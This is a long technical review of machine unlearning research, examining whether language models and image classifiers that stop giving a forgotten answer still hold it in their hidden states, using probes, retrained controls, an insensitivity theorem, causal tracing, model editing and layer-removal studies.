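One MUSE question asks in which year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. LLaMA2-7B answers 2004 after unlearning with NPO, 2000 with SimNPO, and 2001 with SAM, where it adds that the article gives 2002. A probe at layer 28, with three blocks remaining, produces 2005 for all three models, although for the SAM model it then repeats a meaningless syllable.

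This is not strong evidence that the models kept the BBC article, because a model that had never seen it could have inferred the year of the stag party. Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, and the press covered it widely.

The example also compares a newly trained readout at layer 28 with the model's own unembedding at layer 31. If a newly trained unembedding at layer 31 also produced 2005, the last three blocks would not have removed the answer, and the error would come from how the model's own unembedding reads the final state.

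Some of the leakage is visible in the models' answers without a probe, because the models had forgotten only part of the material. On the news questions, NPO lowered the output score from 63.7 to 41.3 and SimNPO lowered it to 47.1. On TOFU, the share of correct answers fell from 26.7% to between 15.6% and 18.6%. The best of 64 sampled answers scored 75.9 on TOFU for NPO and 96.7 for RMU, compared with 84.3 for the original model. A model can guess correctly by chance in 64 attempts, but any answer it reliably produces must be present in its last hidden state.

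### Why RMU passes one probe and fails another

After RMU, the removed knowledge looked almost completely erased in the multiple-choice probes of Li and colleagues. Both probes are linear, although the two tests are usually called "linear" and "generative". Each probe multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, but they differ in what the matrix has to produce and how many hidden states it can use.

A multiple-choice probe reads one hidden state and chooses among four letters, so it depends on the model having already compared the options. Reisizadeh and colleagues note that a model can fail this test if unlearning only disturbs the ranking of a few candidates at a single position. Sharma and Trivedi recovered more knowledge from an RMU model when their probe judged each option separately.

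The generative probe writes its answer one token at a time and doesn't have to compare options. The model's lower layers process each token the probe writes, and the probe reads the new state to write the next one. If the states on a virology question still indicate the right group of technical words, the probe can write something relevant even if the model could not have picked the letter of the correct option.

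The generative probe is also much larger. In Zephyr-7B, a full unembedding has about 131 million weights, while a probe for four letters needs about 16,000. If the generative probe's training set came from all 1,273 WMDP biology questions, it contained roughly a thousand correct answers. The grader gives partial credit, so the probe could have gained points by learning from these what a typical answer about dangerous pathogens sounds like. Some of RMU's apparent leakage may therefore come from the probe.

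Asking for free-form answers is not enough on its own to reveal the knowledge that RMU leaves in a model. Feng and colleagues tested RMU and NPO models on WMDP in three question formats. Both methods lowered the success rate in two of them. In the third, where the models had to generate an answer, RMU lowered the success rate but NPO raised it. The generative probes ranked the two methods in the opposite order, so part of the difference must come from the probe's training and not only from the question format.

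### Could the probe have learned the answers itself?

A probe tested on held-out questions can't have memorized their answers, but it could still learn them from other questions about the same author. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting the data by question rather than by author. With a random split, the probe would train on about 16 of each author's 20 questions and be tested on the other four.

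Suppose one of the 16 answers mentions an author writes historical fiction, and a test question asks for the genre of one of her books. To answer it, the probe only has to connect states that contain her name with the words "historical fiction". With about 263 million weights for 320 training questions, it has ample capacity to learn this connection. Keeping all the questions about some authors out of the training set would remove this shortcut.

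Two controls would show how much the probe itself contributes. The first trains the same probe on a model retrained without the forget set, whose hidden states cannot contain anything from that set. The second shuffles the answers among the training questions, which shows how well a probe can do just by learning what answers usually look like. Reisizadeh and colleagues report neither control. They do show that probes recover less from models trained with their own method, PARS, so the probe cannot account for everything recovered. But PARS trains a model specifically to resist probes of this kind, which could make its hidden states hard to use for reasons unrelated to the facts.

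Without a retrained model, even a difference between layers is hard to interpret. Late hidden states are closer to the model's output, so a probe will probably produce better text from them whether or not the model contains the answer, and the retrained model might show the same improvement in later layers.

The comparison with the output has a similar problem. A model that had never seen a BBC article would still reproduce some of its names and common words when continuing from its opening. An overlap of 0.0 is lower than that model would score, so a probe could raise it just by making the text fluent again. The experiments show that a trained probe can get more out of these models than they output, but not how much of the extra came from the forget set.

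*Compared to What?* (2026) also tests a model that was never taught the facts, and this control changes the results. The paper compares readings from unlearned and never-taught models using AUROC, the probability that a random reading from the unlearned model is higher than one from the never-taught model. A value of 0.5 means that the readings don't distinguish the models. Linear probes at block 21 gave 0.54 for both NPO and RMU. The probes' accuracy on the forgotten facts was 10% for RMU and 11% to 17% for NPO, compared with 10% for the never-taught model.

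The same probes detected knowledge that remained in frozen layers, so they were not simply too weak to find anything. But further training restored the facts faster in the NPO and RMU models than in the model that was never taught them, so the unlearned models had retained something that a linear probe could not detect.

### Random labels in 2024

The idea that fine-tuning leaves hidden states readable predates these experiments. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) trained Llama2-7B on 21 tasks with two answer options each, including science questions, reading comprehension and entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They then trained it further on the same questions with randomly chosen answers, using an output-level loss.

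Afterwards they trained linear probes on the fifth-to-last layer to judge whether an answer was correct. The random labels had barely changed the probes' accuracy. Results were similar at most other layers, except the very early and very late ones.

This matters most for tasks like entailment, where the model also began to guess on new questions. On science questions and physical common sense, it gave near-random answers to the questions it had trained on but still answered new ones correctly, so there was little forgotten knowledge for a probe to recover. Surprisingly, training on random answers to science questions left the model good at science but made it guess on entailment. The effect depended more on which task the model was tested on than on which task it was trained on.

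These experiments test skills, and a probe can partly learn a skill from up to a thousand labeled examples. The stable accuracy shows that the model kept the features needed for the task, but not that it kept a specific fact, because a probe could not learn where an invented author was born from examples about other people.

### What image classifiers show

Research on image classifiers often uses retrained controls, and the results give reason for caution. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer turns these into a score for each class. Here a probe is a new final layer, trained on the frozen features with correct labels for every class, including the forgotten one.

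The table shows results for ResNet-18, a standard image network, after it had forgotten one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The results come from *An Illusion of Unlearning?* and *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026). All the unlearned and retrained networks recognized at most 0.5% of the images in the forgotten class with their own final layer.

| Network | What the training does | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* | Probe accuracy on the forgotten class, Yong and colleagues |
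|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Retrained | never sees the class | 77.4% | 45.1% |
| Random labels | assigns random classes to the forgotten images | 92.5% | – |
| SalUn | does the same, but changes only the most relevant weights | 92.6% | – |
| UNSIR | damages the weights with noise, then repairs them on other classes | 85.3% | 54.2% |
| SCRUB | departs from the original on forgotten images and imitates it on others | 74.8% | 46.0% |
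| NegGrad+ | gradient ascent plus ordinary training on other classes | 67.1% | – |
| SVD | projects out directions typical of the class | 61.8% | – |
| SSD | weakens the weights most important to the class | – | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | projects the features just before the final layer | – | 83.4% |

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, random labels, SalUn and UNSIR left the removed class easier to read than retraining did, but SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD did not. After SCRUB, for example, a probe recognized the class with 75% accuracy, compared with 77% in the retrained network, so the 75% is not evidence that SCRUB failed to forget. On CIFAR-100, a probe recognized the removed class more accurately in the retrained network (85%) than in the original (75%).

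The two retrained networks also differ by 32 points, although the dataset and the type of network are the same. The networks and probes were trained differently, so a control from one study can't serve as the baseline for another.

Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) found the same effect more widely in *Forgotten but Recognizable*. Across 21 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes, a linear probe recognized the forgotten classes 78.4% of the time in retrained networks and 80.1% in the originals. In one CIFAR-100 test, its accuracy was 75.5% on a retrained network but only 4.6% on a network with random weights. The probe was therefore using features that the network had learned from other classes. A network that can tell cats from horses has features for fur and legs, and these probably help to recognize dogs too. For this reason, *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) treats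 absolute probe accuracy as insufficient and uses a difference score to measure information specific to the forgotten class.

Language models also need a retrained control, but the effect is probably smaller than in image models. A photograph of a dog shows the dog, but a question about an invented author's birthplace gives a retrained model little to infer the answer from, apart from hints such as the author's name. This fits the 10% accuracy of the never-taught model in *Compared to What?*. High probe accuracy on arbitrary facts would therefore be much better evidence of retention than high accuracy on image classes, provided the probe can't use related questions as a shortcut. WMDP falls between the two, because a model with good general knowledge of biology can work out some of the answers.

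The location of the forgetting doesn't carry over to language models either. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, several methods reached zero accuracy on the forgotten class when they trained only the final layer, leaving the features below it exactly as they were in the original network. That final layer has separate weights for each class. A language model's unembedding has weights for each token, not for each author, and the words in a forgotten answer also occur in many other texts, so hiding one author there without affecting the rest would be much harder.

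### Where leakage peaks

In LLaMA2-7B, Reisizadeh and colleagues found leaked answers to news questions mainly in the later layers, while the article text was readable across a wider range. They targeted layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of that model with PARS, and layers 8 to 14 of the 16-layer Llama. Neither their results nor the random-label probes suggest that leakage peaks in the earliest layers, where the model has usually not yet computed the answer. The differences also appear late in image classifiers. Yong and colleagues compared four stages of ResNet-18 with a retrained network, and at the first three stages even the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with the retrained one.

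In the broadest test with a retrained control, Song and colleagues measured how readable the forgotten names were in the middle-to-late layers of 398 models unlearned on TOFU. Their measure, J-Access, is normalized so that the retrained model scores 0 and the original scores 1. The names were more readable than in the retrained model in 85% of the unlearned models, and significantly so in 73%.

| Method | Median J-Access | Models above the retrained level |
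|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.00 | 46% |
| IdkDPO | 0.59 | 87% |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 85% |
| SimNPO | 0.62 | 98% |
| AltPO | 0.75 | 85% |
| RMU | 0.88 | 83% |
| UNDIAL | 0.88 | 100% |
| IdkNLL | 1.00 | 100% |

The generative probes had suggested that NPO leaves some of the knowledge readable. In *Compared to What?*, however, NPO also pushed the answer below the never-taught level in the middle layers, with an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.42 when the researchers decoded the hidden states into words. This suggests that NPO suppresses the answer through much of the network, not just at the output. The generative probes may have detected a form of the knowledge that these readouts miss, or they may have supplied some of the answers themselves.

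RMU shows a different pattern. Decoding into words revealed a partial trace of the knowledge in the middle layers, with an AUROC of 0.76, and no sign that the late layers suppressed the answer again, as expected from an early edit that leaves the later blocks unchanged. Linear probes missed this trace, and again found no more than in a model never taught the knowledge.

The ranking also depends on the measure. UNDIAL had the highest Unlearning Depth Score of eight methods, which suggests thorough erasure, but its median J-Access was close to the original model's. The two results may come from models trained with different settings. Among the RMU models that Song and colleagues examined more closely, J-Access was 0.05 in one configuration and 0.59 in another.

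## Why can a model stop giving an answer without losing it?

A language model's hidden state affects its output only by making some tokens score higher than others. If training removes those differences in score, the model stops giving an answer that its hidden state still contains.

Suppose a model's final hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is +2 if the company in the question belongs to Apple and −2 if it belongs to Sony. The second is always 1. The vocabulary has three tokens, and the unembedding has two weights for each token, one per number.

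| Token | Original weights | Weights after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| "Apple" | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| "Sony" | −1, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| "unknown" | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1 |

For a company that Apple owns, the original logits for "Apple", "Sony" and "unknown" are 2, −2 and 1, and the softmax gives "Apple" a probability of 72%. After unlearning, the logits are 1, 1 and 2 for a company that Apple owns, and −1, −1 and 0 for one that Sony owns. The two sets differ by 2 for every token, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The model therefore gives "Apple" 21%, "Sony" 21% and "unknown" 58% for both companies. But the first number is still +2 or −2, so a probe that checks its sign can identify the owner every time.

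Training could have the same effect without changing the unembedding. If the state had a third number that all three tokens already weighted equally, an earlier layer could move the +2 or −2 into it and set the first number to zero.

### The insensitivity theorem

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. They choose a direction $v$ in the final hidden state $R$ and write

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi$$

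where $S$ is the sensitive content, such as the owner's name, and $r_0$ is the average state. Along $v$, $\mu_S$ is the average position for content $S$ and $\zeta$ is the remaining variation. Variation at right angles to $v$ goes into $\xi$.

With $W$ for the unembedding, $Wv$ lists every token's weight on the direction $v$. The direction is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if all these weights lie within $\varepsilon$ of some common value. In the toy example, $\varepsilon$ is 1 for the original weights on the first number and 0 after unlearning. The theorem then gives two bounds:

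$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S) \qquad\qquad I(S; R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. $Z$ is the output token, $C$ is the question and the answer so far, $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\zeta$, and $N$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ is spread. The unembedding limits how much the output can reveal, through $\varepsilon$. The minimum information in the hidden state depends only on the layers before the unembedding.

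The proof of the output bound works much like the toy example. Changing the content moves the state along $v$ by some distance $d$. Apart from a shift common to all tokens, no logit changes by more than $\varepsilon d$, so the two output distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon^2 d^2/2$ in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much distributions differ. Averaging over pairs of contents gives the bound. If the weights after unlearning were 0.51, 0.49 and 0.5 instead of exactly equal, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.01. With Apple and Sony equally common, the variance is 4, so the output could reveal at most 0.0004 nats of information about the owner. Identifying the owner with certainty would take 0.69 nats.

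Since $\varepsilon$ and $\mu_S$ can vary independently, a model's output can reveal nothing while its hidden state contains any amount of information. The theorem does not show that training produces such a model. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from their generative probes that current methods work mainly by making the unembedding insensitive, but they do not measure $\varepsilon$ in an unlearned model. One could measure it by finding the direction that best separates the answers and comparing the token weights along it before and after unlearning. Hong and colleagues found that the unembedding barely changed overall, so if insensitivity is the cause, earlier layers may have moved the facts into directions to which the unembedding was already insensitive.

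The theorem's assumptions also fit real models poorly. They treat $\zeta$ and $\xi$ as noise independent of the context, but a transformer computes its hidden state from the context with no randomness. The theorem measures what the output reveals about $S$ to someone who already knows the context. A question with one correct answer already determines $S$, so this quantity is zero for any model, even one that answers correctly. The lower bound is zero whenever $\mu_S$ takes only a few separate values, as in the toy example, even though the state there reveals the owner completely. The central argument still holds, because two states that differ only along an insensitive direction produce almost the same output.

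### Is hiding the easier solution?

Training might hide an answer instead of removing it for several reasons. An output-level loss acts directly on the last layers and reaches earlier layers only through them. The retain loss might hold early features in place because other knowledge depends on them. Training might also stop as soon as the model no longer gives the answer. Most tests of these ideas use image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times.

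Changing only a classifier's last layer can make it seem to have thoroughly forgotten a class. Head distillation, a method from *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024), trains that layer to copy the original network's outputs with the forgotten class masked out. On CIFAR-10, it did very well on tests that measure only outputs.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* derives what such a last layer should look like. It starts from a network trained for so long that the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean, $\mu_k$, with the means spread evenly. In such a network, the last layer's weight vector for each class points toward that class's mean. Suppose the features stay fixed while gradient ascent on class $k$ and ordinary training on the other classes change the last layer. The best weights for class $k$ are then

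$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The vector now points directly away from the class it used to recognize, so every other class gets a better match. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 changed in a similar way: the weights for the forgotten class no longer lined up with its features, while those for the other classes mostly did. But the derivation assumes that the features stay fixed, so it can't explain why they would.

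The same paper blocks this shortcut. At the start of each pass through the data, it sets the last layer's weights to the current class means, which prevents training from turning a weight vector away from its class. Training on random labels then left the network with 81% accuracy on the forgotten class, compared with 0% when the last layer was free to change, so random-label training had depended heavily on the shortcut. With UNSIR, accuracy still fell to 13%, and a probe's accuracy fell from 85% to 31%. UNSIR could therefore change the features when the shortcut was blocked.

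The paper shows the whole course of unlearning in only one case, which used random labels to make a network forget airplanes. Output accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, but a linear probe's accuracy stayed almost flat until the end. Stopping training too early therefore can't explain why the probe could still identify airplanes in this network.

This doesn't rule out a related explanation, that the loss almost stops changing the model before the knowledge is gone. Once a network fits its random labels, the gradient is small however long training continues. NPO similarly gives less weight to answers that have already become unlikely. Stronger training does seem to remove more from language models, since NPO had a higher Unlearning Depth Score when Lee, Kim and Jo chose a higher learning rate.

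### How much of the gradient is in the late layers?

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the loss acts on different parts of a ResNet-18 by computing the squared length of the gradient in each region before any unlearning. The network has a small input layer, four stages of two blocks each, and a final layer called the head. The table shows the combined share of stage 3, stage 4 and the head.

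| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on the forgotten class | 92% | 81% |
| Random-label loss used for unlearning | 99% | 89% |
| Ordinary loss on the other classes | 95% | 79% |

On CIFAR-10, stage 3 contributed only about 9 of the 92 points. The features changed in a similar pattern. Their similarity between the original and unlearned networks, measured by CKA, stayed high through stage 3 and fell in stage 4.

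Habbati and colleagues argue that this concentration also explains why it matters little which weights a developer selects for training. SalUn trains only the weights with the largest gradients on the forgotten class, but training the same number of randomly chosen weights, or all the weights, left the class just as recognizable in the features. In their view, the gradient already determines where most of the change happens.

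But the late layers receive most of the update largely because they contain most of the weights. In a ResNet-18, stage 3, stage 4 and the head hold about 94% of the weights, so a gradient spread evenly over the weights would have 94% of its squared length there. For the forgotten class, the share is close to that on CIFAR-10 (92%) and well below it on CIFAR-100 (81%). The gradient is about as concentrated for the other classes, so the pattern is not specific to forgetting. Transformer blocks are usually all the same size, so this result gives little reason to expect the same concentration in a language model.

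### Training only the earlier layers

Habbati and colleagues then tested whether forgetting requires changes in the late layers. They froze stage 4 and the head and trained everything before them on the same random-label loss. They call this an early mask, but it includes six of the eight blocks, so it also covers the middle of the network.

A linear probe and a prototype test measured what remained in the final features. The prototype test averages the features of five images from the forgotten class and checks whether other images of that class are closer to this average than to the averages of other classes.

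| Network | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Prototype, CIFAR-10 | Prototype, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 4 and head frozen | 0–4% | 96.8% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| SalUn | 0% | 98.0% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Retrained | 0% | 91.8% | 87.4% | 41.5% | 25.4% |

In all 60 runs, the network stopped recognizing the class although its late weights had not changed. The earlier layers had presumably moved the images of that class to places in the feature space that the frozen late layers assign to another class. The images still lay close together there, so a new classifier could easily pick them out. This resembles the version of the toy example in which an earlier layer moves the fact and the unembedding stays the same.

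So a network can stop giving an answer without any edits to its late layers, and edits to its early layers do not necessarily erase the answer. The probe is fairly weak evidence for the second point, because its 96.8% is only 5 points above the retrained network's score. The prototype test on CIFAR-10 is much stronger evidence, with 92.1% against 41.5%.

On CIFAR-100, SalUn lowered the prototype score to the level of a retrained model, but the probe still identified the class as well as before. A developer who used only the prototype test would wrongly conclude that SalUn had erased the class.

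Forgetting without late edits also took a little longer, typically two or three passes through the CIFAR-100 data instead of one. Tripling the learning rate hardly lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10, to 96.4%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the network's accuracy on the other classes by 3 to 6 points.

Early edits seem to affect language models differently from image classifiers. After ELM's early edits, linear probes found almost none of the hazardous knowledge in the late hidden states. The difference may arise because an image, unlike a question, already contains the information the network needs for the answer. A classifier's frozen layers can pass that information along even if it no longer leads to the right label. But a language model's later layers may never retrieve a fact if the early states are wrong.

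### Forgetting that nobody intended

A neural network that learns a second task often becomes much worse at the first, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The late layers change most, even though the loss for the second task has no term for the first and so doesn't reward suppressing what the network learned earlier.

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained three types of image network on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. The similarity (CKA) between the networks' representations before and after the second task stayed high in the early layers and fell in the late ones. Freezing the earliest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the networks learned it. Resetting the late layers to their weights from before the second task restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the early layers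 restored far less. Resetting late weights locates the damage more precisely than restoring late MLP coefficients does in a language model, because it does not also undo the effects of changes in earlier layers.

Ramasesh and colleagues trained a linear model on activations from throughout each network after the second task and found that much of the first task was still readable.

| Network | Accuracy before the second task | Accuracy after it | Linear model on the activations | Linear model on an untrained network |
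|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 54.3% |
| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |

After forgetting, the linear model relied less on the late layers and more on the earlier ones.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a separate probe for each block. The ResNet's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%. In the last block, CKA fell to 0.22, but the probe's accuracy fell by only 5.7 points. In the block before it, CKA fell to 0.31 and the probe's accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Probes on the first two blocks improved slightly. The late layers were the most affected, but they lost much less information than you would expect from CKA alone.

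A simplified network shows how this can happen without any damage to the features. Ramasesh and colleagues hold the features $g$ fixed and train only the last layer on the new task. One training step then changes the outputs for an old image $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \left(g(x)\cdot g(x')\right) \frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where the sum runs over the new images $x'$, $L$ is the loss on the new task and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The outputs for the old image can change a lot if its features overlap with those of the new images, although its own features stay exactly the same.

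These results suggest that further training commonly causes large changes in late hidden states, at least in image networks, and that such changes don't specifically indicate that unlearning has hidden something. The comparison with unlearning is limited, because each task in the CIFAR-10 experiments had its own final layer, and the old task's layer could stop matching the features while the network learned the new task. A language model uses one unembedding for everything, and unlearning trains directly on the material to be forgotten.

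Work on catastrophic forgetting also provides some evidence about the retain loss. A common remedy is to mix examples from the old task into the new training, which is essentially what a retain loss does. When Ramasesh and colleagues increased the share of old examples, the hidden states changed less, and the reduction was largest in the late layers. The early layers were fairly stable even without old examples, so early features in these networks did not need a retain loss to preserve them.

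Habbati and colleagues found that the gradient for the other classes was also mostly in the late layers, so at the start of unlearning the retain loss does not act mainly on early features. But because the network already performs well on those classes at that point, the gradient is weak evidence of how strongly the retain loss would counteract any later changes to the early layers.

In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) choose to train the layers of a language model where the gradient is large for the forget set relative to the retain set. They report that this works better than training only early layers. The ratio is therefore a useful guide for choosing layers, but the result doesn't show whether the retain loss keeps early layers stable when a developer trains all layers. One could test this by unlearning the same facts with and without a retain loss,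 stopping both runs at the same level of forgetting, and comparing how much each layer has changed.

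## What do the results show about where knowledge is stored?

A language model seems to retrieve most facts in its early and middle layers and to use its late layers mainly to turn the result into words. But the evidence comes mostly from averages over many facts, and nobody can reliably tell which layers store a particular fact. Unlearning experiments are weaker evidence about where facts are stored than they seem, because a layer can change, stay the same or restore an answer for reasons unrelated to storage.

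### Tracing facts through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, the experiment behind most accounts of where models store facts. It is the form of activation patching that adds noise to a subject's name and then restores clean hidden states one at a time. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise on "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" as its city from 92% to 0.1%. The indirect effect of a hidden state $h$ is the amount of probability that restoring it brings back:

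$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noisy, } h \text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single state at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring late-layer states at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to compute its output from them. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

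A restored state could bring back "Seattle" because it already contains the city, or because it identifies the building for later layers. To distinguish these explanations, Meng and colleagues restored states while keeping the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the lowest states identify the subject and the MLPs above them add facts about it. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern.

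From this they proposed that MLPs in a range of middle layers store facts about a subject and add them to the state at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store any fact equally well. The layers they call middle start quite early. Layer 15 of 48 is at the end of the first third, and their default layer for editing facts in GPT-J is layer 6 of 28.

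This broadly agrees with Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which early MLPs enrich the subject's state and attention later extracts the answer. To measure enrichment, they took the 50 tokens that the subject's state at layer 40 of GPT-2 promotes most and calculated the share that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs lowered this share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way lowered it by less than 30%.

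But when an attention head extracted the right answer, it did more than copy the top entry in the subject's state, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head directly mapped the subject to the answer. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Part of the stored knowledge may therefore be in attention weights in the middle and late layers, where a search confined to early MLPs would miss it.

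### Edits work in most layers

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters the last matrix $W$ of a single MLP. If $k_*$ contains the MLP's coefficients at the last token of "Space Needle", and $v_*$ is an output that would make the model answer "Paris", the new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

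Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how coefficients vary across ordinary subjects and helps limit damage to other facts.

On one benchmark, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited question is weak evidence of where the knowledge is stored. Meng and colleagues rely more on the finding that ROME's edits also worked when the question was reworded and did not change answers about similar subjects.

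Hase and colleagues asked whether the edit works better at the layer to which a fact traces. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, and many had their strongest effects outside the range that editing methods usually change, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at several layers and scored the result as

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

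where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the tracing effect and the edit score had a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's scores. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably came from failures at that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. Other experiments in the paper left more variation to explain. Hase and colleagues used four editing methods on five tasks, including one that lowers the probability of the true answer, much as output-level unlearning does. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, while tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points and was also not much use for erasing facts.

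They argue that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose five blocks each add 1 to the score of "Seattle". An edited block that adds 10 to the score of "Paris" will give "Paris" the higher score whether it comes before or after them, provided the later blocks do not cancel its contribution. Many layers could therefore store a fact, and some happen to do so. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, not where it is best to intervene.

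Another possibility is that tracing is too unstable to locate a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a prompt about the tower being the most iconic structure somewhere. These prompts aren't quite equivalent, since "France" or "Europe" could also complete the last one. But if rewording the prompt moves the result by four to eight layers, tracing could hardly predict the best layer to edit, even if facts did have definite locations.

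Tracing and editing sometimes agree better when results are averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared them in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The two measures' correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers well past those that tracing picked out. These findings are compatible with the main result of Hase and colleagues, which concerns differences between individual facts. They suggest that tracing can be a reasonable guide to a broad range of layers in some models. Researchers still use it that way. For example, *Moir* (2026) traces six models and edits the seven adjacent layers with the largest total effect in each.

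### Removing the late layers

If a model can answer questions without a layer, it doesn't need that layer's weights to store the answers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, applied this idea to seven models with 32 to 80 layers. To remove $n$ layers, they found the $n$ consecutive layers across which the hidden state rotates least, deleted them, and joined the remaining parts. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text, a step they called "healing".

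Removing more layers left accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, nearly flat until it dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. The removable layers were mostly late ones, but not the very last, which changes the hidden state a great deal. In Llama-2-70B, deleting layers backward from the second-to-last worked almost as well as selecting which layers to remove, once the model had been healed with brief fine-tuning.

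Gromov and colleagues suggest that early layers may play a critical role in storing knowledge, or that current training methods may fail to make proper use of the late layers. Both could be true, but if the late layers are merely underused, another way of training might store facts there, and the lack of facts there now would tell us little about transformers in general.

The late layers still matter, however. The error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily with every layer removed, even after healing. In Llama-2-70B, scores on grade-school math problems and on a test of common-sense reasoning fell as soon as any layers were removed. MMLU scores were robust to layer removal even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so answer length did not cause these drops. Gromov and colleagues therefore suggest that early layers store and retrieve knowledge while late layers do more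 complicated computations.

MMLU is a lenient test of storage, though. A model may need only a rough association to choose among four options, but it needs the exact fact to name an author's birthplace unaided. Some of the rising error on ordinary text could also come from lost facts that MMLU doesn't cover. Gromov and colleagues leave open whether knowledge is concentrated in the early or middle layers or spread across all the layers.

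One could apply the same procedure to an unlearned model. If its late layers mainly suppress an answer that earlier layers still retrieve, deleting the late layers might bring the answer back. Healing alone might also restore it, so the comparison would need a second copy of the unlearned model that keeps all its layers and gets the same healing.

### When has the answer formed?

Kim and colleagues tested more directly what late layers contribute, using a grafting experiment they call hijacking. Their retrained Llama-3.1-8B model predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about authors who were not in its training data, and 100% when it received the original model's hidden state at the current token.

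A state grafted from the original model after the last layer will almost always produce the original model's answer, because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after it. These should be nearly the same in two models fine-tuned from a common starting point. The informative part of the result is how much earlier the graft begins to work.

Kim and colleagues call the layer where this happens the formation–readout boundary. Let $t$ be the correct next token after the text $x$, and let $g_k(x)$ be the token that the retrained model predicts when it receives the original model's state after layer $k$. The boundary $b(x)$ is then

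$$b(x) = \min\left\{\ell : g_k(x) = t \ \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\right\}$$

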